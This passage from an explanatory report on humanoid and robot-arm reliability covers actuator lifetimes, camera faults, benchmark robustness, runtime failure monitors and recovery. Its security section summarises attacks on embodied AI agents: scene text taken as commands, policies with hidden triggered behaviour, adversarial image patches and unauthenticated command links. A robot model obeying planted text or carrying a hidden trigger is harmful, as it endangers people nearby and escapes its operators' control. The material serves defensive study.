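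The same researchers tried ASAP on their arm and found it little better than the factory controller, because its corrections grew too large and destabilized training. That result comes from the developers of a competing method, who tested it on one homemade arm with high gear ratios. Their own method assumes that each joint's inertia is constant, which is a poor approximation for motors with little gearing. Like any controller, it also cannot add torque that the motor lacks, so a robot running at the limit of its motors still needs a simulator with accurate torque limits.

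### The parts that break first

An accurate actuator model is of little use once the actuator breaks. Hands are among the weakest parts of humanoid robots. Fast Company reports that finger-sized joints wear out more easily than large ones, and an expert it interviewed called tendons, the cables that pull the fingers, tricky.

Published lifetimes for robot hands vary enormously. In a Chinese news report from July 2026, *人形机器人的寿命短板* (彭, 2026), a manager at a robot company complained that some hands from the supplier Inspire Robots had failed after about 50 lifts of 5 kilograms. Inspire replied that the case was not representative and that its hands had lasted up to a million cycles in tests under load. The first figure comes from a dissatisfied customer and the second is the supplier's best result, so neither describes a typical hand.

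According to a research manager at the warehouse robot company Geek+, hands from leading suppliers last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, and a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day. At that rate, a hand lasts between 30 and 63 days. Those were fairly simple hands with few moving joints. Durability is hardly a problem for two-fingered grippers, the manager said, but they can't pick up everything a warehouse stocks. Geek+ chose three fingers, partly because this leaves more room for sturdier motors and cables.

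Parts that don't move can also fail. *Understanding Robots* reports that some of Agility Robotics' older humanoids occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had flexed out of position over time. Neither a lifetime test of the leg motors nor a test of a new robot standing upright would have found this fault.

### From one actuator to a whole robot

Manufacturers often state a component's mean time between failures (MTBF), which is easy to misread as its lifetime. Suppose a company runs 1,000 actuators for 500 hours each and ten fail. Dividing the total of 500,000 hours by ten failures gives an MTBF of 50,000 hours, or almost six years of continuous running. But no actuator ran for more than 500 hours, so the test would not show it if the gears wear out after 5,000 hours.

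The failure rate of many products follows a "bathtub curve" as they age. It is high at first because units with manufacturing defects fail early, then stays low and fairly constant until parts begin to wear out, when it rises again. A mean time between failures (MTBF) normally describes only the flat middle of the curve. Many humanoid robots are new designs, so they may still be on the steep early part. A robot hand that lasts a month reaches the wear-out stage within weeks.

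Even on the flat part, a component's MTBF says little about a robot with many components. If any failure stops the robot and failures are independent, the failure rates add up. For *n* identical actuators, the chance of running for *t* hours without a failure is:

$$P = e^{-nt/\text{MTBF}}$$

For a humanoid with 30 actuators, each with an MTBF of 50,000 hours, the results are:

| | One actuator | 30 actuators |
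|---|---|---|
| Mean time between failures | 50,000 hours | 1,667 hours |
| Chance of no failure in 100 hours | 99.8% | 94% |
| Chance of no failure in 2,000 hours | 96% | 30% |

Two thousand hours is about a year of single shifts. To raise the robot's MTBF to 10,000 hours, each actuator would need an MTBF of 300,000 hours. The calculation leaves out the hands, battery, wiring, circuit boards and software, so a real robot would fail more often. Actuator failures are also not fully independent, because a hot building or a faulty batch of chips can affect many actuators at once.

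### Walking with a dead motor

If the robot in this example could keep working after losing any one actuator, its chance of getting through the 2,000 hours would rise from 30% to about 67%. Researchers have made the most progress towards this with four-legged robots.

In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained a 68-kilogram robot to cope with a sudden loss of power in one of its 12 joints. In each simulated attempt, a randomly chosen joint weakened at a random moment. The failures started at 25% of normal torque and became more severe as the policy improved. The policy had to infer that a joint had failed from the robot's last three sets of measurements, since it received no direct signal of the failure. It could also change how quickly the legs stepped.

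In simulation, knee failures were generally the hardest to handle, and the robot often switched to walking on three legs. After a hip failure, it could still use the damaged leg for balance. Most of the benefit of past measurements came from including just one set, taken 20 milliseconds earlier. Comparing two sets can show whether a joint is responding, which is not visible in a single set.

The researchers then cut the torque of a rear knee on the physical robot as it walked across a flat floor, and it kept walking. They did not report a success rate. They produced the fault in software, which let the knee swing freely, whereas a motor with broken gears might jam. A second team tested a smaller robot, the Unitree Go2, in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026). With both hind legs switched off, it moved by dragging its body.

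Arms benefit less because another joint can't always take over. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, estimating each joint's strength more than tripled a two-legged robot's score on flat ground, but added only 6 to 15 percentage points to an arm's success rates. *FT-WBC* (2026) describes a further problem for robots that have both legs and an arm, which is that a failed leg joint can limit where the arm can reach as well as upset the robot's balance. For now, the realistic goal of fault tolerance is to let a robot get to a safe place rather than keep working.

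### Whether hardware or models hold robots back

Roboticists disagree about whether software or hardware is now the tighter limit. One told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, in 2025 that solving the "generalized robot brain" would be only about 20% of the way to any real impact. A partner at AgiBot, a Chinese manufacturer, told 彭 that the company had struggled to find parts that met its standards and had stationed a quality engineer at a supplier for more than three months.

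Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, instead sees the main gap in how robots handle complex tasks. In TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime*, Su argues that robots fail quickly at such tasks when they are not well trained for them. Demonstration videos can't settle the question because, as Newman (2026) points out in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, a video may show the one success in 100 attempts.

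There is good evidence that models limit which tasks a robot can do. In Artificial Analysis's simulated humanoid test, no laundry ended up in the washing machine, even though no motor overheated and no hand wore out. People also record training demonstrations by operating robot arms themselves, which shows that the arms can physically do many tasks that policies still fail.

Hardware limits how long a robot can keep doing a task and adds to the cost of the work. ChinaTalk reports that the best robot hands from Sharpa, a leading maker, cost $50,000 each. If such a hand lasted 400,000 grasps, it would cost 12.5 cents per grasp, or at least $1,000 a day at a warehouse's pace. Robots can already move boxes, so for that job durability matters more than further intelligence. Agility likewise says in Instrumental's *How Much Complexity Do Humanoid Hands Need for Manufacturing?* that its customers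 want load capacity and durability more than humanlike hands, so its robots use simple grippers.

For varied work in homes, models still limit robots more than hardware does, but they are improving quickly. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 achieved a 64.9% success rate on the simulated RoboDojo benchmark, far above many specialized robot models. Unless robot hands start to last longer, hardware will become the main limit for more and more tasks.

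## Faulty sensors and tampered commands

A policy computes commands from its inputs even when they are wrong. If a camera sends an old image, the policy still produces an action chunk, and the controller carries it out as long as the motion stays within the arm's limits.

### A dark camera and a frozen one

Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, tested what happens when one of a robot's two cameras fails. The scene camera covers the whole table, and the wrist camera covers the area in front of the gripper. The researchers either blacked out one camera or froze it, so that it kept sending the image from the moment of the fault. The other camera, the instruction and the measured position of the hand stayed correct. Two VLAs, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T, made 450 attempts per condition in the LIBERO simulator:

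| Fault from the start | π0.5 success | GR00T success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Scene camera dark | 28.9% | 51.6% |
| Scene camera frozen | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Wrist camera dark | 13.1% | 12.2% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 3.6% | 0.0% |

The physical effects differed more than the success rates. On one group of ten tasks, the researchers recorded how often π0.5 did the following in 150 attempts with each state of the wrist camera:

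| | Working | Dark | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Moved another object more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Kept contact force above 100 newtons for a quarter of a second | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% |
| Exceeded a joint's speed limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

A force of 100 newtons is about the weight of 10 kilograms. One likely reason for the shoving is that a frozen image never shows progress. If the cup was ten centimeters away when the camera froze, it stays ten centimeters away in the image, and the policy keeps sending the hand forward.

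When the wrist camera went dark after the gripper had closed, policies trained without the hand's measured position dropped the object in 28.7% (π0.5) and 42.7% (GR00T) of attempts. Policies that had this measurement dropped it in 4.0% and 6.7% of attempts, respectively.

The researchers repeated part of the experiment on a physical WidowX arm, which had to put a block in a bowl. π0.5 succeeded in all ten attempts with working cameras, nine with a dark scene camera, five with a frozen scene camera and none with either wrist-camera fault. In two of the nine successes with a dark scene camera, the arm also touched something it shouldn't have. These samples are small. The simulated arm had moved closer to its joint limits when a camera froze, but the physical arm did not do so consistently.

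Training with faulty images helps a robot succeed when a camera freezes, but it can also increase contact with the wrong objects. When the team blacked out a camera in 20% of the training samples, π0.5's success rate rose from 2.7% to 53.0% with a frozen scene camera and from 0% to 30.0% with a frozen wrist camera. In a version without the hand's measured position, the same kind of training raised the share of time spent touching the wrong objects from 5.9% to 10.0% when the wrist camera froze.

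### Detecting an old image

Software can detect a black image by checking the brightness of its pixels, but a frozen image looks like any other good image. A program that checks the robot's commands for anything unusual would also find almost nothing at first. Suh and colleagues compared the direction of each movement command with the direction under working cameras, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite. With a frozen wrist camera, the median was at least 0.99 during the first second and around zero between 2.5 and 4 seconds.

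Repeated images don't prove that a camera has frozen, because the view also stays the same when the robot pauses. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses the joint angles and recent commands to calculate how the gripper should have moved in the image. If the arm has moved and the picture hasn't changed, the picture is old. In 2,000 simulated attempts with both cameras frozen, the program stopped π0, the AI model controlling the robot, every time, after an average of two more small movements. With the stopping function removed, the robot carried out about 259 more commands after the program had detected the fault.

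A simpler rule that holds the robot still whenever its images are old did badly. When the images ran three frames late throughout, π0 succeeded in 76.2% of attempts without protection, 86.0% with ActFovea and 0% with the simple rule, because it never released the arm. With frozen cameras, the simple rule held the arm still about 97% of the time but never ended the attempt. Yu and colleagues count all of those attempts as unprotected failures, which is strict given that the arm was mostly stationary.

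### Unfamiliar conditions

Images can also be accurate but unlike those in training. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by changing one condition at a time in the LIBERO tasks. Their benchmark has 10,030 variants, 1,599 of which alter the camera's view, according to *DIVA* (2026). Some turn the camera by only 2 to 10 degrees, while others move it to as much as twice its original distance. Under the usual rules, developers train only on the unmodified tasks.

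The table includes two models that Fei and colleagues tested, along with w²VLA, from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), and the model in *ΔWAM* (2026).

| Model | Unmodified tasks | Camera | Lighting | Object placement | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 13.8% | 85.0% | 68.9% | 58.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 56.4% | 88.7% | 74.2% | 79.5% |
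| w²VLA (June 2026) | 88.6% | 9.8% | 87.0% | 67.3% | 88.6% |
| ΔWAM (October 2026) | 98.2% | 60.9% | 86.8% | 58.4% | 91.2% |

Camera position remains a serious weakness. The best competitor in the October comparison failed about a quarter of the camera variants. Models have improved faster at handling unfamiliar starting poses of the arm, where π0 succeeded in 6.0% of attempts and ΔWAM in 96.2%. Changes in lighting do less harm, partly because a wrist camera's close view changes little when the room changes. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports success rates of 98.3% under changed lighting and 82.1% with changed object placement, so some models cope well with both.

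More varied training data can fix a weakness that developers anticipate. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with varied conditions, and its success rate with altered cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Its success rate from unfamiliar starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. OpenVLA-OFT also did worse under pairs of changes than expected from its results under single changes.

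On a physical robot, the size of the drop depended heavily on the policy. Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, gave a two-armed robot four jobs, including cleaning a dish and unzipping a bag, with 50 trials per job and setting. ACT is a smaller policy that takes no written instructions and learns each job from scratch. The average success rates were:

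| Policy | Familiar objects and places | Objects moved | Objects moved and unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 72.3% | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| ACT | 48.3% | 17.8% | 5.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13.0% | 6.5% | 6.0% |

π0 lost only 5.5 points when objects moved, compared with about 25 on the changed layouts in LIBERO-Plus. The physical demonstrations had included varied starting positions, which may explain part of the difference. The exact figures deserve some caution, because several of the underlying rates are odd percentages, which 50 trials cannot produce. The difference between π0 and ACT is far too large for that to matter.

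### Passing a test while ignoring the instruction

To test whether OpenVLA-OFT used its instructions, Fei and colleagues gave it a blank one. On one group of ten tasks, its success rate hardly changed. The small drop in its success rate when instructions were reworded may therefore not be evidence of good language understanding.

When researchers kept the scene but changed the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero. The robot usually went for the original object because the policy had learned which movement belonged to which scene. Several policies had also learned where the target normally was. Extra objects on the table had little effect on their performance, but moving the target greatly reduced it.

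The standard test could not reveal this because each scene came with the same task as in training. A policy can ignore an input and still score well if that input never changes the right answer. A useful test therefore changes only the instruction or only the position of the cup. Near-perfect scores on the unmodified tasks are weak evidence that a policy responds correctly to such changes.

The same fault can appear on a physical robot. In one of Zhang and colleagues' trials, a robot told to put a sponge in a pot started its dish-cleaning routine instead.

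### Deliberate interference

Faults happen by chance, while an attacker can choose the input that does the most harm. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, collected 58 studies of attacks and 61 of defenses up to August 2026. Five of their classes concern a robot's sensors, software and command links. A study can count towards more than one class:

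| Class | What goes wrong | Main remedy | Attack / defense studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered scene | The model treats text it sees as an order | Let only authorized users set goals | 10 / 5 |
| False sensor signals | An image, sound or distance reading is wrong | Cross-check the sensors | 29 / 20 |
| Altered model or training data | The policy contains hidden behavior | Check where data came from; sign updates | 16 / 12 |
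| Exposed network links | The robot obeys the wrong sender | Authenticate every command | 6 / 2 |
| Forced stopping | The robot freezes when it is needed | Plan a safe default state | 5 / 18 |

These numbers measure researchers' interest, not danger. Network links have the fewest defense studies per attack study. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found a similar imbalance, with cybersecurity receiving less attention than physical safety.

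Text in a robot's surroundings can mislead it even when the camera works perfectly and the wording is harmless. A sign that reads "turn left" is useful to visitors, but it should not override the robot's instruction to take a cup to a shelf. Filtering out malicious wording therefore doesn't solve the problem. The software has to track where each piece of information came from and what that source is allowed to change. The effect of such attacks is hard to measure. Liu and colleagues warn that counting an attack as successful whenever a model accepts a harmful instruction overstates the physical risk, because the robot may be unable to carry it out.

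Yu and colleagues tested one kind of false sensor signal in simulation. A fixed pattern over part of both camera images cut the success rate of π0, a robot-control model, from 93.0% to 49.3%. A program called ActFovea restored it to 90.3% by locating the pattern, reconstructing the image behind it and checking the resulting commands before the robot moved. ActFovea relied on clean images from the start of the attempt and a pattern that stayed in place, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of interference.

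**Altered models and data.** A policy with hidden behavior can be designed to perform normally until a particular object or phrase appears, so ordinary tests will not expose the behavior. A digital signature on an update proves that nobody changed the file after the developer signed it, but not that the training data was clean, so Liu and colleagues also call for records of the data's origin.

### Commands from the wrong sender

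Three official warnings in 2026 concerned robots that could accept commands from unauthorized people. PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, uses a protocol that does not require authentication by default, according to *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), an entry by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. The entry lists the vulnerability's severity as 9.3 out of 10. With message signing switched on, PX4 rejects unsigned messages. *ICSA-26-090-02*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, passes on PX4's recommendation to enable signing on every link except USB.

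The second case involved Yarbo, which makes yard robots. *CVE-2026-10557 Detail*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes login details that were identical for every user and robot. Replacing them would not have been enough. According to a related NIST entry, any valid login could send commands to any robot in the worldwide fleet because the system did not check permission for each machine. Besides authenticating the sender of a command, a system has to check whether that person may control that particular robot.

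The third warning, CISA's *Universal Robots Polyscope 5* (2026), covered a flaw in software for industrial arms that let an attacker bypass authentication and run code. The manufacturer released a fix and said its robots were not designed to be directly accessible from the internet, according to TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot*. CISA knew of no attacks that used the PX4 or Universal Robots flaws when it published its advisories. An earlier alert, WaterISAC's *CISA ICS Alert* (2020), describes a weakness in robot motion software that affected many manufacturers.

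### Valid commands at the wrong time

A genuine, signed command can still be unsafe if it arrives late or twice. If a robot carries out "move five centimeters forward" twice, its hand moves ten centimeters. A command to move to a fixed position is safer to repeat, because the hand is already there, but if it arrives late it can move the hand back to a position it has left. "Resume" may be correct when an operator sends it but dangerous two seconds later if someone has reached into the robot's workspace.

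Each command therefore needs a number *n*, which rises with every message, and a time stamp, both covered by the signature. The robot accepts the command only if the signature is valid and

$$n > n_{\text{last}} \quad\text{and}\quad t_{\text{now}} - t_{\text{stamp}} \le T_{\max}$$

The first condition rejects repeats and the second rejects late arrivals. The right maximum age, *T*max, depends on how fast the scene changes. If the cup moves along a belt at 0.5 meters a second and the gripper can tolerate an error of 2 centimeters, *T*max is 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04 seconds. The timestamp should be the time the camera took the image, since a command computed from an old image is out of date even if it arrives quickly. The clocks must also agree closely, because an error of 30 milliseconds would use up most of the 40 milliseconds allowed.

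### When stopping is unsafe

Disconnecting a robot that is under attack can cause harm, while an office computer can usually be disconnected safely. A drone that loses its link is still in the air, a balancing humanoid falls if its motors lose power, and an arm that opens its gripper drops whatever it is holding. The Franka arm stops after 20 lost commands, a rule that suits a machine bolted to a table better than it would suit a drone or a balancing humanoid.

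An attacker may also want a robot to stop, and any rule that halts it on suspicious input gives them another way to do that. Liu and colleagues describe studies in which false inputs made robots freeze or repeatedly refuse to act, and argue that losing a robot at a critical moment can be as serious as a dangerous movement.

The safe default state therefore has to suit the machine and its task. An arm can hold its position with the gripper closed, as ActFovea does by repeating the last gripper command. A drone might hover and then land, and a humanoid might lower itself to the ground. The program for reaching that state has to be on the robot, because it must work after the link is lost.

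## Detecting failure during a task and recovering

A robot can retry, ask for help or move to a safe state only after a program detects that the task is going wrong. An operating system returns an error code when an ordinary program tries to open a missing file, but a policy gives no such signal. Its action chunks have the same format whether the gripper is holding the cup or has dropped it, and moving an empty gripper breaks none of the arm's limits. The robot can therefore move its empty gripper to the shelf, open it and finish without any of its software detecting a problem.

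Developers can add a runtime monitor, a program that checks the policy's behavior while it acts and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. Agia describes two patterns it has to catch. In erratic motion, successive action chunks conflict. For example, the arm starts to pass an obstacle on the left, then on the right, and may hit it. In the other pattern, the motion is smooth but the task does not advance, for example because the gripper stalls above the table or puts the cup in the wrong place. The monitor has to detect erratic motion quickly because it can break things. A lack of progress is usually less urgent and takes longer to recognize.

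### How Sentinel works

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduced Sentinel, a monitor with a separate detector for each pattern. The detector for erratic motion uses the overlap between chunks. Suppose a chunk has 16 commands and the robot executes eight before it switches to a new chunk. Commands 9 to 16 of the old chunk then cover the same moments as commands 1 to 8 of the new one, and they should be similar if the policy is behaving consistently. The detector works in four steps:

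1. Each time the policy runs, it samples many possible chunks instead of one.
2. It compares the old samples with the new ones over the shared moments and computes a distance *D* between the two sets.
3. It adds this distance to a running total for the attempt.
4. It raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold γ:

$$\eta = D_1 + D_2 + \dots + D_j > \gamma$$

The detector needs many samples because a policy may have two equally good routes around an obstacle. One sample might go left and the next right, even though the policy's options have not changed. The running total also catches jitter too slight to produce a large jump.

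The detector works less well when the policy runs very often. On a simulated pushing task, it caught 95% of failures when the robot executed eight commands between computations, but only 61% when it executed two. Little changes over two commands, so successive chunks look alike even in a failing attempt.

To detect a lack of progress, Sentinel sends a video of the attempt so far to a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that can interpret images. The prompt describes the task and gives the elapsed time and the time limit. The model must answer "ok" or "failure". GPT-4o, which most of the 2024 tests used, took 14 seconds on average to reply, which is acceptable only because these failures are less urgent. When given a single image instead of the video, it classified every successful attempt at a simulated box-closing task as a failure.

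Sentinel raises an alarm if either the chunk comparison or GPT-4o detects a failure. Agia reports a test in which a physical robot had to push a chair into place, using ten successful and ten failed attempts. The chunk comparison detected eight failures with one false alarm, and GPT-4o detected nine with no false alarms. Together they detected all ten, with one false alarm. In simulated attempts that failed mostly through lack of progress, the chunk comparison detected only 44% of failures, while the combination detected 93%.

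An unfamiliar scene is not a reliable sign of failure. When Agia changed the sizes of the boxes in the box-closing task, the policy still succeeded in 41% of attempts. Monitors that checked only for unfamiliar images raised an alarm in all of those successes, while the best version of the chunk comparison raised one in 7% of them.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Sentinel's developers set the threshold from successful attempts, using a method called conformal calibration. Suppose they record 19 successful attempts and set the threshold at the highest total among them. If a new successful attempt takes place under the same conditions, its total is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The chance that it is the highest, and so sets off a false alarm, is 1 in 20, or 5%. In general, *M* calibration attempts can guarantee a false-alarm rate no lower than

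$$\frac{1}{M+1}$$

The chair test used ten calibration attempts. Its threshold was nominally set for a 5% false-alarm rate, but ten attempts are too few to guarantee a rate below 9%.

The guarantee assumes that new successful attempts come from the same distribution as the calibration attempts, so it no longer applies if the lighting, objects or policy change. The false-alarm rate is per attempt, so a robot that completes 200 tasks a day at a 5% rate may still raise about ten false alarms daily. The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets that the developers might have recorded, and an unlucky set can give a higher rate. Because it covers only successful attempts, it doesn't guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch.

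*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* advises leaving out attempts that succeeded in an unacceptable way when calibrating a failure monitor, such as closing a box but damaging its lid, because the monitor would otherwise treat the damage as normal. The robot's own attempts are also better for calibration than the training demonstrations. A policy drifts into situations that its human demonstrators never entered, and a monitor calibrated on demonstrations raised many more false alarms.

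In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) used recorded failures as well, which let them set targets for both false alarms and early detection. Their monitor, VLA-TuG, gives no threshold if the data cannot support the targets. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the target. When it did give a threshold, it met both targets every time on familiar tasks, but on new tasks it met the false-alarm target in only 40% to 86% of experiments. A conventional conformal method always gave a threshold, and it met the false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of experiments on familiar tasks and at most 21% on new ones. Its misses on familiar tasks are consistent with its guarantee, which applies only on average.

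### VLA-FAIL

Sampling many chunks at every step is too slow for a large VLA. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that adds only one to three milliseconds to each computation. The monitor combines two signals and, like Sentinel, raises an alarm if either crosses its threshold.

**Action chunk consistency** compares each chunk with the overlapping part of the previous one and needs no extra samples. It measures the distance between the planned hand positions and divides it by the speed of the motion, because a one-centimeter disagreement matters more when the hand is moving slowly and precisely. It then averages the result over time, since an occasional change of plan is normal.

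**Last-layer distance** looks inside the network. Just before the policy outputs its commands, it has an internal list of numbers, *f*, for each command in the chunk. The monitor measures how unusual this list is compared with the training data:

$$s = (f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)$$

Here μ is the average list in the training data, and Σ describes how much each number normally varies and how the numbers vary together. A deviation therefore counts for more where the numbers normally vary little. The monitor uses the highest value in the chunk.

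The researchers tested VLA-FAIL on six physical tasks with π0.5 and a smaller VLA called X-VLA. Many attempts took place under unfamiliar conditions to provoke failures. With thresholds set from 20 successful attempts and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per signal, the results on five tasks were:

| Task | π0.5: failures caught | π0.5: false alarms | X-VLA: failures caught | X-VLA: false alarms |
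|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks (precision) | 82% | 14% | 52% | 0% |
| Stack T (precision) | 66% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| Drawer (many stages) | 69% | 33% | 96% | 7% |
| Kitchen (many stages) | 89% | 12% | 100% | 14% |
| Mixer (depends on the instruction) | 33% | 0% | 92% | 17% |

The published figures for the sixth task are identical for both models, which is probably a copying error. Some of the false-alarm rates are based on a dozen successful attempts or fewer. With 20 calibration attempts and a 5% target, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so one unusual attempt can raise it enough that many failures go undetected. On the Blocks task, last-layer distance alone caught only 3% of π0.5's failures.

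Chunk consistency works best when an unfamiliar situation makes the robot move jerkily, while last-layer distance works best when the robot keeps retrying the same action. Seligmann and colleagues point out that both signals can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. The policies that reached for the soup when told to pick up the tomato sauce could fail in this way. A vision-language model that compares the video with the instruction is more likely to detect these failures.

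### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor with good detection figures can still be wrong most of the time if failures are rare. Suppose 1% of attempts fail, and the monitor catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successes. In 10,000 attempts:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt fails | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Attempt succeeds | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

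Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, or about one in six. Podolinsky and colleagues give the general formula. If *p* is the share of attempts that fail, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

If the policy failed 30% of the time, 89% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. As the policy improves, each alarm is less likely to be real. For half of the alarms to be real at a 1% failure rate, developers would have to bring the false-alarm rate below 1%. A conformal guarantee at that level requires more than 100 successful calibration attempts.

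Calling a person after every alarm would mean 590 calls to catch 95 failures. It makes more sense for the robot to pause and run a slower check first. If that check confirmed 90% of the real failures and 10% of the false alarms, the person would be called for about 86 real failures and 50 false alarms. This assumes that the two checks err independently, which is optimistic if both use the same camera.

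### Monitors that keep learning

Developers normally train a monitor once and leave it unchanged, even when they later update the policy. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) measured how much this worsens the monitor's predictions. They used 434 recorded attempts by four VLAs on low-cost SO-101 arms, and switched to a different task and policy version without giving the monitor any signal of the change.

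Their measure is the chance that a monitor gives a failed attempt a higher risk score than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They compared scores only from the early part of each attempt, so that a monitor could not do well just by tracking elapsed time. On one set of simulated tasks, failed attempts always ran to the time limit, so elapsed time alone would have identified every failure with 10% false alarms. The unchanged monitor scored 0.62 on the task it had learned and 0.54 after the switch.

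Resetting the threshold cannot fix this, because it doesn't change which attempts get the higher scores. The researchers instead refit the last layer of the monitor's network after every attempt, using only whether the attempt had succeeded or failed. The monitor's average score after the switch rose to 0.66. The refitted and unchanged monitors scored the same for the first ten attempts, but by attempts 21 to 30 the refitted one scored 0.71 and the unchanged one 0.51.

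The threshold τ adjusts separately, and only after successful attempts:

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + 0.05 \times (\text{alarm} - 0.1)$$

"Alarm" is 1 if the monitor raised a false alarm and 0 if it didn't. Each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005, so the changes cancel out on average when one success in ten sets off an alarm. In simulation, the overall false alarm rate stayed between 8% and 9%, but it rose to between 19% and 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together.

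A score of 0.66 is still weak, and the researchers replayed recordings instead of running the monitor on a live robot. Learning also made the monitor slightly worse when nothing had changed. In use, if an alarm stopped the robot, nobody would find out whether the attempt would have succeeded, and the monitor would lose the information it learns from.

### Why robots repeat a failed action

Without outside help, current policies rarely recover from their own mistakes. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) trained four policies on 100 demonstrations per task and tested each policy 20 times on each of four tasks: moving a pen, putting it in a holder, packing snacks and sorting blocks by color. They counted how often a policy recovered after something went wrong.

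| Policy | Attempts that succeeded | Chances to recover | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 56% | 26 | 8 (31%) |
| Wall-X | 51% | 39 | 8 (21%) |
| ACT | 34% | 31 | 2 (6%) |
| SmolVLA | 33% | 31 | 1 (3%) |

The numbers are too small to tell whether π0.5 or Wall-X recovers more often, but both recovered clearly more often than the other two policies. Recovery also depended on the task. The four policies together recovered 11 times out of 62 when packing snacks and once out of 39 when sorting blocks.

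More than 90% of each policy's failed attempts involved a repetition loop, in which the robot repeated a movement without making progress. This is probably because many policies respond mainly to the current image. If the gripper misses the cup and returns to where it was, the policy receives nearly the same image and computes nearly the same chunk of actions.

This makes simple retries less useful than they appear. If a grasp works 70% of the time and each try is independent, the robot succeeds within three tries 97% of the time. But if it repeats the same miss, three tries are hardly better than one. Backing off before retrying helps because it gives the policy a different view and starting position.

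### What follows an alarm

*Assessment and Failure Recovery in Remote Vision-Language-Action Deployment*, a thesis, combines these steps in a method called Failure-Aware Recovery (FAR). FAR is for robots whose policy runs on a distant server, and needs no extra sensors or retraining. It compares the gripper's queued commands with measurements from the gripper, which on a physical robot are the motor's load and position. If the fingers close past the width of a cup without meeting resistance, the grasp is empty. If the load disappears while the arm is carrying the cup, the cup has slipped.

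FAR then does the following:

1. It discards the commands still in the queue, because the policy computed them before the failure.
2. It makes a short recovery motion of limited size.
3. It refreshes the information that the server holds about the attempt.
4. It requests a new chunk from the robot's new position.

Discarding the queued commands matters most when chunks are long, because a chunk of 50 commands can keep an empty gripper moving towards the shelf for a second. A robot that uses real-time chunking (RTC) must also stop matching new chunks to the old one, because the old plan has failed.

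In the thesis's tests of FAR, deliberate human interference made the gripper close on nothing. FAR raised the success rate from 32% to 100% for π0.5 and from 40% to 82% for SmolVLA. These are large gains for such a simple check, but the tests produced the kind of failure that FAR detects. It would not detect that the robot had firmly grasped the wrong cup.

A retry is also the wrong response if the cup has broken or a person has reached into the workspace. VLA-TuG therefore predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress, when it raises an alarm. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest taking the three most likely types and preparing for the riskiest, which could mean a retry, a handover to a person or a stop. On unfamiliar tasks with a physical robot, however, the monitor's top prediction was only 8% more accurate than always choosing the most common type. In one demonstration,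 the monitor paused a robot that was about to miss a toy mushroom, and the robot succeeded after a small correction towards the mushroom. The researchers did not measure how often such corrections work.

A sensible rule is for the robot to retry a few times, each time from a different position, and then call a person. The person can see things the monitor does not measure and can show the robot what it should have done. If nobody is available, the robot should move to the safe state chosen for it. None of these monitors is reliable enough to protect people, so that still requires separate, certified safety functions.

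### Learning from corrections and failed attempts

A policy trained only on good demonstrations has few examples of recovery to learn from, because skilled operators seldom make the mistakes the policy makes. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trained a VLA on the model's own attempts as well as on demonstrations. The method, called RECAP, begins with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots and then repeats three steps for each task.

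The robot attempts the task, and the developers label each attempt as a success or a failure. An expert can take over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake, which adds examples of how to recover from it.

A second network learns to estimate how many steps remain until success. Its output, *V*, runs from −1 to 0, where 0 means the task is complete.

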